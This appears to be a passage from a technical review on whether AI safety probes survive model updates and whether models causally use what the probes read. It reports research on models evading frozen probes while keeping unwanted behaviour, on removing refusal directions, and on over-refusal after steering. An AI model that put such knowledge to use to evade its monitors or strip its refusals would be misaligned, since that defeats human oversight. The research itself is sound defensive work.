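At the layer used in this test, the old and new probes had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Other kinds of training moved the direction much further. Narrow training on harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. After such training, the cosine similarity was 0.58 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 to 0.49 in two Qwen models. The difference from 0.97 is partly due to the choice of layer. The Llama figure comes from layer 56, where training on the characters gave 0.82 and a more intensive form of character training gave 0.40.

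When directions move this much, the old and new probes can disagree about the size of an effect. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled probe scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1, then measured how much emergent misalignment raised the scores of statements denying historical atrocities. In Qwen 3 8B, the scores rose by 0.16 when the original and misaligned models each had their own probe, and by 0.52 when the old probe was used for both. In Llama, the corresponding rises were 0.29 and 0.48. Both probes support the conclusion that the statements moved towards "true", but neither reliably measures how far.

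Sometimes the old probe's direction still works and only its scale is wrong. After the more intensive character training, the old probe's scores for the characters' false beliefs rose by just 0.04 relative to other false statements, compared with 0.20 for a refitted probe. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the old direction but reset the scale's 0 and 1 points using the new model's scores, the relative rise was 0.39, so the outdated scale had hidden a change that the old direction could detect.

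### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Evan Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* is the broadest measurement of stale probes. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four properties, at six layers, with five random subsets of the training data. The models then went through up to twelve updates while the probes stayed frozen. This produced 2,520 complete cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and subset. Duan defined a large drop in advance as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC, and counted a probe as unusable when its AUROC fell below 0.70.

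Some of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA, which reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training small matrices that add to them. A developer can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA trains them on top of a quantised model.

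| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General quantisation (8-bit or 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

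The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning was clear in both models. This makes sense, because developers design quantisation to preserve what the model computes and use fine-tuning to change it. Merging the LoRA matrices had practically no effect, so the cause was the change in weights rather than how the developer served the model.

The percentages are less precise than the count of 1,680 fine-tuned cells suggests. Those cells come from only four fine-tuning runs per model, because the merged versions repeat the three LoRA runs, and cells from the same run share layers and prompts. The study is strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make probes stale, but another set of runs could give a rate well above or below 43%.

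The property mattered almost as much as the kind of update:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Request to refuse (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

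These figures cover all the updates, including quantisation. The last column gives the change in the share of positive examples that a probe catches when the threshold allows 1% false alarms. A monitor for high-stakes situations typically lost only 0.014 in AUROC, but at that threshold it missed nearly 12 more of every 100 positive examples.

Training a model on a behaviour doesn't necessarily damage the matching probe. Probes that detect requests the model should refuse stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning for safety. But the personal-information probes degraded most after fine-tuning for privacy, which taught the model to rewrite text without personal details. Duan suggests that these probes may also depend on fine details of the text, which the model represents in weaker directions that training shifts more easily.

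In 42 cases where Duan refitted the probe on the updated model, the new probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. The property was still readable, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it.

Operators with many probes may not have time to check all of them after every update. Duan trained predictors to estimate how much each probe's performance would drop, using only information available before the update, such as the layer, the probe's original score and the spread of the activations. For a kind of update absent from the predictor's training data, predicted and actual drops had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For a new language model, the advantage over simple averages was only 0.03. Such a predictor can help operators decide which probes to check first, but it can't replace checking them.

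### Repairing a stale probe without labels

Refitting needs labelled examples. If the operator still has the old version of the model, a realignment map can repair the probe without them. The researcher runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and fits a matrix A, sometimes with an offset c, that carries the new activations h′ back to the old ones h by minimising

Σ ‖A h′ᵢ + c − hᵢ‖²

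The frozen probe then reads A h′ + c in place of h′.

For example, suppose a harmful prompt has the activation (2, 1) in the old model and a harmless one has (1, 2). A probe with weights (3, 1) scores them 7 and 5. Further training then turns every activation (x, y) into (x + y, 2y + 1). The two prompts move to (3, 3) and (3, 5), and the frozen probe scores them 12 and 14, so the harmless prompt now scores higher. Inverting this map recovers the original activations and the scores of 7 and 5. A rotation could not recover them, because training also stretched and shifted the activations.

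Duan tried this repair on 216 cells. In 105, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need it, and realignment repaired the other 111. The success rule was lenient, requiring the map only to recover half the lost AUROC or bring the score above 0.70, but the repaired probes did much better. Personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. As controls, Duan used random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts. Both made the probes worse, so the recovery depended on the real correspondence between the two versions of the model.

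Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same pattern under more severe drift. Probes matched to the model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training in all six pairs tested. An affine map (a matrix plus an offset) restored their performance in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required stretching or shearing in about 16 to 64 dimensions.

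By contrast, Alpman and Altun found that rotations transferred probes between unrelated models better than more flexible maps did. Two versions of one model probably correspond more closely, so a flexible map can learn a real relationship between them and is less likely to erase weak directions.

A realignment map is fitted to reproduce the old model's activations, and therefore the old probe readings. This can hide a real change when the probe measures a property of the model rather than of the prompt. For example, if fine-tuning has made a model treat a false statement as true, a map fitted on similar statements could map the activation back to one the probe reads as "false". Duan's labels mostly describe the prompt, so this problem hardly arises there. When a probe tracks beliefs or intentions, a repair made without labels needs to be checked against the updated model's behaviour.

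The anchor-based probes of Bakker and Louizos, which need no fitted map, also lost less performance than standard probes when the model changed. The operator only has to recompute the anchors' activations after each update.

### When the information is gone

No map can restore information that training has removed. Dingeto describes a case involving natural-language autoencoders, in which one network writes a text explanation of an activation and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. Training the model itself to move its activations closer to their reconstructions can make the explanations fit better. But the reconstructions leave out much of the detail in the activations, and this training removed that detail from the activations too.

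Both the old probes and freshly fitted ones failed at every strength of the training objective that Dingeto tried. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, did not change, so an ordinary check of the model's quality would have missed the problem. Without the refitted probes, this failure would have looked the same as the drift that an affine map could repair.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a model can move its activations across a frozen probe's boundary and keep the unwanted behaviour. A probe used as a training target therefore also needs checking with freshly fitted probes.

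### Large rotations and small losses

Tsatsos reached a more reassuring result. The probes came from four base models. Each had two successors, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by training the base model on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe one, had rotated in each successor. All the AUROCs in the table are for XSTest.

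| Base model | Base | Distilled, frozen | Distilled, refitted | Angle | Chat, frozen | Chat, refitted | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

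The direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The successors were easier to probe than the base models, and the frozen probe trailed the refitted one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so it had become slightly outdated even where its score rose.

A short calculation shows why a turn of 35° can cost so little. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means lie d′ spreads apart. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one is then also normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

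AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the two classes form round clouds, and the line between their means has turned by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the probe sees a separation of d′ cos θ. Its AUROC becomes Φ(d′ cos θ/√2).

| AUROC of an aligned probe | After 17° | After 35° | After 60° | After 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
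| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so the frozen probe keeps 82% of the separation, and its AUROC falls by a smaller fraction than that when the classes are well separated. For the distilled Llama model, the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.930, from which the formula predicts 0.887 for the frozen probe. The frozen probe scored 0.897.

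The angle also doesn't show whether a frozen probe has lost accuracy, because a direction can turn in more than one way. Suppose the class means differ by 2 along the axis a probe reads, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe's AUROC is then 0.92. If training turns the difference by 35° without changing its length, only 1.64 of it remains along the probe's axis, and the AUROC falls to 0.88. If training instead keeps the original difference and adds one of 1.4 along a perpendicular axis, the direction also turns by 35°, but the frozen probe still scores 0.92 and a refitted one could reach 0.96. Tsatsos's results look more like the second case, since a refitted probe did better on every successor than the original probe had done on the base model.

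On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so didn't affect its output. The chat models showed no consistent difference from the prediction, and Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory.

Distillation rotated the safety direction and 38 control directions by similar amounts. Tsatsos built the controls from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Without them, a reader might take a rotation of 35° as a sign that the training had specifically altered how the model represents harm.

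The frozen probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models, even though their AUROC stayed stable. At their default threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the base models.

An earlier paper, *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025), also found that probes trained on base models often transferred to their chat versions. It studied probes for information that chat models decline to give. The probes worked best for properties whose representations persisted through chat training.

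### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree less when we compare probes for the same property. Duan's most stable probes used XSTest, the dataset that Tsatsos used, and only 7.9% of them had a large drop. Duan's heavy losses were in probes for personal information and for harmful requests from another dataset. Both studies found that XSTest probes usually stay accurate, but neither shows that a different harmfulness probe will.

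The definition of a large drop also exaggerates the differences between Duan's properties. By the formula above, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 must lose more than a third of its separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, while a probe that starts at 0.848 falls that far after losing less than a fifth. Converting Duan's median scores gives a loss of separation of about 8% for XSTest, 12% for high-stakes situations, 12% for harmful requests and 31% for personal information. These figures are rough because they combine medians and assume normal distributions, but they suggest that the first three properties were about equally robust and only personal information was much more fragile.

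The amount of training alone does not explain the results. Distillation on 800,000 samples is a heavier intervention than Duan's LoRA runs, but it did less damage. Reinforcement learning also gave mixed results. In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos tested checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning and found activations almost identical to the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 and AUROC changes of at most 0.002. Because those checkpoints had hardly changed, they can't show whether a probe stays accurate after a substantial change. Ravulapalli and Chadha's checkpoints had clearly changed, so the name of a training method is a poor guide to how much drift it will cause.

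The details of training may matter more. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, but kept representing them correctly for orders of magnitude more steps. The time until behaviour changed was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the time until the representation decayed was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time until behaviour changed and quadruple the time until the representation decayed. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made the representation decay sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented the decay.

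This could explain why two fine-tuning runs that change behaviour equally have different effects on the representation. But Luo and colleagues measured whether a model gave similar activations to interchangeable expressions. If training rotated the whole space, both activations would rotate together, so the measure would barely change even though a frozen probe could fail. The long delay they found is therefore better evidence about refitted probes than about frozen ones.

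The content of the training data matters too. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their emergent-misalignment models at a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate they used for the historical characters, yet the truth direction moved further in the misaligned Llama model. The two kinds of training also differed in the number of examples and in how the updates were scaled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content, but learning rate alone can't easily explain the larger movement.

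How well a probe holds up may also depend on which model the further training starts from. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used invented documents to change what models treat as true. They either trained the finished chat model directly or trained its base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. On Qwen3-14B, a frozen truth probe originally separated real from fictional things with an AUROC of 0.84. This fell to 0.65 when the chat model was trained directly and to 0.75 when the update came from the base model. After a further stage of training, the figures were 0.75 and 0.83 respectively. On Llama-3.3-70B, every score was between 0.80 and 0.83 after the same procedures.

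Model size could explain the contrast between those two models, although Tsatsos's probes also stayed accurate on smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters. The lower scores on Qwen3-14B don't necessarily mean that the probe had stopped working. Nutter and colleagues found that the directly trained models gave a higher probability to invented companies being real, and even a probe that still worked perfectly would have scored lower because of that change.

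The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because Tsatsos checked every layer with a difference-of-means probe and found a loss of at most 0.030. Token position could still matter. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text, while Duan used only the final token of a chat-formatted prompt. When Duan read activations from the model's response instead, the loss grew from 0.030 to 0.082. A direct test would be to train Tsatsos's kind of probe on Duan's harmful requests and personal-information examples, then apply it to both the LoRA models and the distilled ones.

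## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can stay accurate through every update and still read information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records whether a request is harmful, the second records whether it contains an alarming word, and only the second affects whether the model refuses. A probe on the first coordinate could be perfect, yet changing that coordinate would never change whether the model refuses. No held-out score can reveal this, because training and testing the probe don't involve the layers after the activation. Researchers have to change the activation and observe the output to learn whether the model uses what the probe reads.

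### Removing a direction and adding it

For a direction v of length one, ablation replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the score h·v is 3. Subtracting 3v = (1.8, 2.4) from h gives h′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has a score of 0. The component of h perpendicular to v doesn't change.

A direction is necessary for a behaviour if removing the direction stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. A direction can have either property without the other. For example, if either of two directions can independently trigger refusal, each is sufficient, but removing one does not stop refusal because the other still works. If refusal instead required two signals at once, removing either would stop it, but adding one alone would not start it.

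### Refusal as a positive control

When an ablation has no effect, the researcher needs to know that the same procedure could have detected a direction that matters. The refusal direction is a good test case. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on validation prompts, so they chose it for its effect on behaviour rather than its accuracy as a probe.

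Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token position, so that no layer could write it back, sharply reduced refusals. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Ablating a refusal direction does not always stop a model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction by editing the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating it from the activations. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, finds a distinct direction for each, and reports that some components of refusal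 survive ablation. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which harmfulness and refusal had separate directions, and a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal.

### Amnesic probing

An older method removes many directions instead of one. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, projected out the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations and, as a control, from activations with the same number of random directions removed.

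| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
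| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes easily detected phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting a word that was visible in its input. When the word was hidden, removing the same information lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, somewhat more than removing random directions did. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task.

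The first row shows a weakness of the method. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys almost all the information in them, whichever directions are removed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties, and for two of them removing random directions did more damage than INLP. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class. For grammatical relations, this lowered word accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered accuracy to 86.8%. BERT still seems to use grammatical relations, but the estimated effect fell from 87 percentage points to between 7 and 15.

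In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) separately measured an intervention's completeness, which is how thoroughly it changes the target property, and its selectivity, which here means how little it changes other properties. The model had to choose a verb for sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They checked each intervention with separately trained probes. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to swap singular and plural scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

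Deleting a subject's grammatical number from an activation may score poorly because every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural. The edited activation therefore matches no real input, and the probes used to check the edit may misread it. Where a property has a natural opposite, swapping its value is usually a better test than deleting it.

### Hidden copies and compensating layers

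Removing a probe's direction may leave the information in place. *Refit the Probe* gives an example in which the model writes a label y twice, so that h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, ablation leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a refitted probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate, and so can the model.

The paper found this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. On that task and one involving permutations, ablating a single probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Probes refitted after the ablation recovered their original accuracy, so the information was still present, and the small drop did not show that the models could do without it. Removing up to 100 directions by INLP reduced above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing the same number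 of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

If ablating one direction has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the property. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a probe on Minerva-7B that recognised false premises with 77% accuracy. Ablating the probe's direction changed only three outputs, as many as ablating an unrelated direction. The paper concludes that the probe did not engage the mechanism behind the model's false answers. That may be right, but the model could also have used another copy of the information. Refitting the probe after the ablation would show whether another copy remained.

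A large effect is more informative about the direction itself. In the (y, y) example, a model that reads only the first coordinate will fail after the ablation, so the direction mattered even though the information survived in the second coordinate. Even complete linear removal can miss information the model uses. In one run, *Refit the Probe* removed 23 directions and reduced a fresh probe to chance, but the model still solved the task.

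Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy compensation in many models. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that much of this compensation comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. Suppose a core neuron adds 10 to the margin of the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3. Removing the core neuron removes both effects, so the margin falls by only 7. In four models judging true and false statements, Ahmad et al. tested 81 later directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of these, 52 opposed the core in proportion to its signal and 16 reinforced it.

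### Ablations that change too much

Setting a score to zero can move it outside its usual range. Suppose harmful prompts score about 9 along v and harmless ones about 5, so the midpoint is 7. Zeroing moves a harmful prompt 9 units, more than twice the distance to the harmless average. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, where +1 is the prompt's own class and −1 is the opposite class, this is a dose of (0 − 7)/2 = −3.5. Moving every score to the midpoint, with h − (h·v − 7)v, removes the difference between the classes and keeps the score in its usual range.

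Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention pushed activations away from their natural distribution. The shift does not undermine a claim about behaviour if it has no effect on later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the shift δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh. But a shift can also activate pathways that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, so the model may behave as the researcher predicted through a mechanism it does not normally use.

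An ablation can also damage unrelated behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examines models whose refusal direction had been permanently removed. It tests them on a decision task in which the original models never refused in 10,800 decisions. Removing the direction shifted how optimistic the models were in both model families. It also changed their expressed confidence, raising it in one family and lowering it in the other.

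To separate such damage from a specific effect, researchers repeat the intervention with a random direction of equal norm (length). *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a response pattern it calls derailing, in two sets of 50 completions:

| Intervention | Derailed, first set | Derailed, second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Random direction ablated | 19 | 23 |
| Fitted direction ablated | 9 | 5 |

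The random ablation changed the text of 42 and 44 completions but hardly affected derailing. The fitted direction therefore had a specific effect, although some derailing remained after it was removed.

A random direction of the same length as the probe's is a weak control for ablation, because activations may vary much less along it than along the probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* therefore also ablated random directions along which activations varied about as much as along the probe's. This reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) adds another negative control, ablating a direction that had already failed validation.

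Experiments that add a steering vector need controls too. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors shifted the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124. The average shift was near zero for random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did.

### Features that the probe and the model share

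A probe's direction can combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* separates the two for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

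Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the output, so their larger effect is unsurprising. The 6% result is more useful because the probe relied heavily on those features, yet they had little influence on the answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing features that contributed only to the probe flipped none of the model's top predictions.

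### Repairing a model's errors

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested sufficiency by trying to correct a model's mistakes. As in their experiments on further training, each prompt assigned tasks to several entities and asked for one entity's task. When the model chose wrongly, they pushed the activation from the chosen answer towards a target answer:

h′ = h + 0.5‖h‖u

where u is a direction of length one built from the probe's weights. In one arm of the experiment the target was the correct answer, and in another it was the answer the probe had decoded. In the third arm, u was a random direction of equal norm. The table shows how many errors each arm repaired.

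| Model and training step | Errors | Correct target | Probe's target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

At the last Pythia-1.4B checkpoint, pushing toward the correct answer repaired 89% of the errors, pushing toward the probe's decoded answer repaired 64%, and pushing in a random direction repaired 8%. The gap between the correct and random pushes shows that the direction of the push mattered as well as its size. Pushing toward the correct answer repaired 67 more errors than pushing toward the probe's answer. These two pushes are identical when the probe decodes the correct answer, so the probe must also have been wrong on at least 67 of the errors.

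Steering that corrects some wrong answers can also spoil answers that were already right. Steering towards the probe's target raised accuracy on all trials from 32.3% to 75.3% at the last checkpoint, but lowered it from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000.

The repairs are good evidence that the direction can control the answer. As Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge, they don't show that the unmodified model uses it. The push is also large, at half the length of the activation. The specificity did not hold on real Python programs, where steering towards deliberately wrong content also repaired errors in every model tested. In the clearest case, the repair rate was 0.49 with the probe's target and 0.33 with the wrong one.

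### A correct probe and a wrong answer

A probe can succeed where the model fails even when the information about the answer is still in the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final activation R equal Z, and let the model's scores for the two answers be S = (0, Z − 2). The model picks the answer with the higher score, so it always picks 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe can read Z from R, but the second score also reveals Z, since it is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1.

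| Correct answer | Activation | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the correct answer is 1, and the probe is right in all of those cases. But the second score is −2 or −1 depending on the correct answer, so the scores identify the answer as well as the probe does. The information therefore reached the output, and the model erred only because the second score never exceeded the first.

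A fair test therefore compares the probe with a second classifier trained on the model's output scores. Since the model computes S from R, the uncertainties must satisfy

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S)

and the difference is the information lost on the way to the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared fitted classifiers on 193 errors at the last Pythia-1.4B checkpoint. The one that read the final activation got 14.0% right and the one that read the scores got 18.1%. Their average log losses differed by only 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. The comparison found no sign of lost information, but with only 20 training examples per class it could easily have missed a modest loss.

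### A necessity check for safety probes

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher proposed that developers ablate a safety probe's direction before relying on it, in addition to testing detection and steering. The researcher tested refusal in three model families and sycophancy in one of them. Steering worked in every case, but ablation did not:

| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
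|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The proposed explanation is that a difference of means can include a confound, such as formality, that varies a lot within each class. To check for this, the researcher removes the direction of greatest variation within the classes and computes the difference of means again. If the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the researcher ablates the old one, and otherwise the new one. On Gemma 2, ablating the old direction raised refusals by 3 points, while ablating the new one lowered them by 17. The check raises an alarm if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour includes zero. Over 22 cases, it found a working direction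 in all 17 where the researcher had identified one, and raised an alarm in the other five.

The Gemma result is a warning that a direction can detect and steer a behaviour even when removing it does not suppress that behaviour. But the researcher chose the 0.80 threshold using the same 22 cases, so those cases can't independently test it. The Mistral difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.49, so it didn't detect refusal in the first place.

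The check also doesn't require refitting the probe, so an alarm could mean only that the model has another copy of the information. Nor does it require a random-direction control, which would help show whether a fall in refusals came from general damage to the model. The researcher takes an alarm to mean that no linear direction at that layer would work, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from testing one or two candidates.

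As motivation, the post cites an observation from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes an attempt to explain why some unwanted actions, such as cheating on tasks, became more common during post-training. Anthropic steered the model with sparse autoencoder features and found that the same feature often affected behaviour differently at different stages of post-training. The card gives no rate for these changes and does not say that any deployed probe failed. The observation suggests, though, that the result of a causal test on one checkpoint may not hold for the next, just as a frozen probe's accuracy may not.

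### When prediction is enough

A company that screens prompts for harmful requests needs a probe score that tracks harmfulness, whether or not the model uses the probe's direction to decide what to refuse. The probe could even be more useful if it is independent of refusal. If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but the model still represents the request as harmful, a harmfulness probe can catch a request that a refusal probe would miss.

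Causal evidence matters when an operator plans to change behaviour by ablating or steering along the direction, or treats a low probe score as evidence that the model is not, for example, deceiving anyone. The inference from a low score requires the direction to be necessary for deception, because a model that can deceive without using it can do so while the score stays low. Showing that the direction is sufficient for deception doesn't support this inference, because the model may have other ways to deceive.

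When developers train a model against a probe, it also matters whether the unwanted behaviour depends on what the probe reads, because training can lower the probe's score without removing the behaviour. This is less likely if ablating what the probe reads stops the behaviour. But that result applies only to the prompts and model version tested, since further training can give the model another way to produce the behaviour.

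## Does a steering vector change the intended behaviour, and only that?

Ravulapalli and Chadha's repairs show that a direction can influence a model's behaviour, but a developer who wants to steer a deployed model also needs evidence that the vector works on most inputs and in free text, and that it leaves the model's other behaviour and abilities unchanged.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

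A popular method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), builds a difference-of-means vector from the activations at the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, much as Nguyen and colleagues built their probes for evaluation awareness. One such question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and choosing the 10 dollars shows short-sightedness. To test the vector, the researcher adds it while the model answers new questions and measures the change in the margin

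m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token.

A steering vector's effect depends on the layer and the strength α. Tuning either on the test questions exaggerates the result, just as picking a probe's best layer on its test set does. *How Far Can You Steer?* applies a stricter protocol to four chat models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. The researcher chooses the layer on validation questions, then chooses the strength that has the largest effect while keeping accuracy losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit. Both choices stay fixed for the final tests on new questions.

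Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by about as much on new questions (0.124 on average) as on the validation questions (0.125). Limiting the loss of benchmark accuracy was harder. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 24 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction could be steered at all, and only 9 of those 24 stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 vectors passed both the behaviour and accuracy tests.

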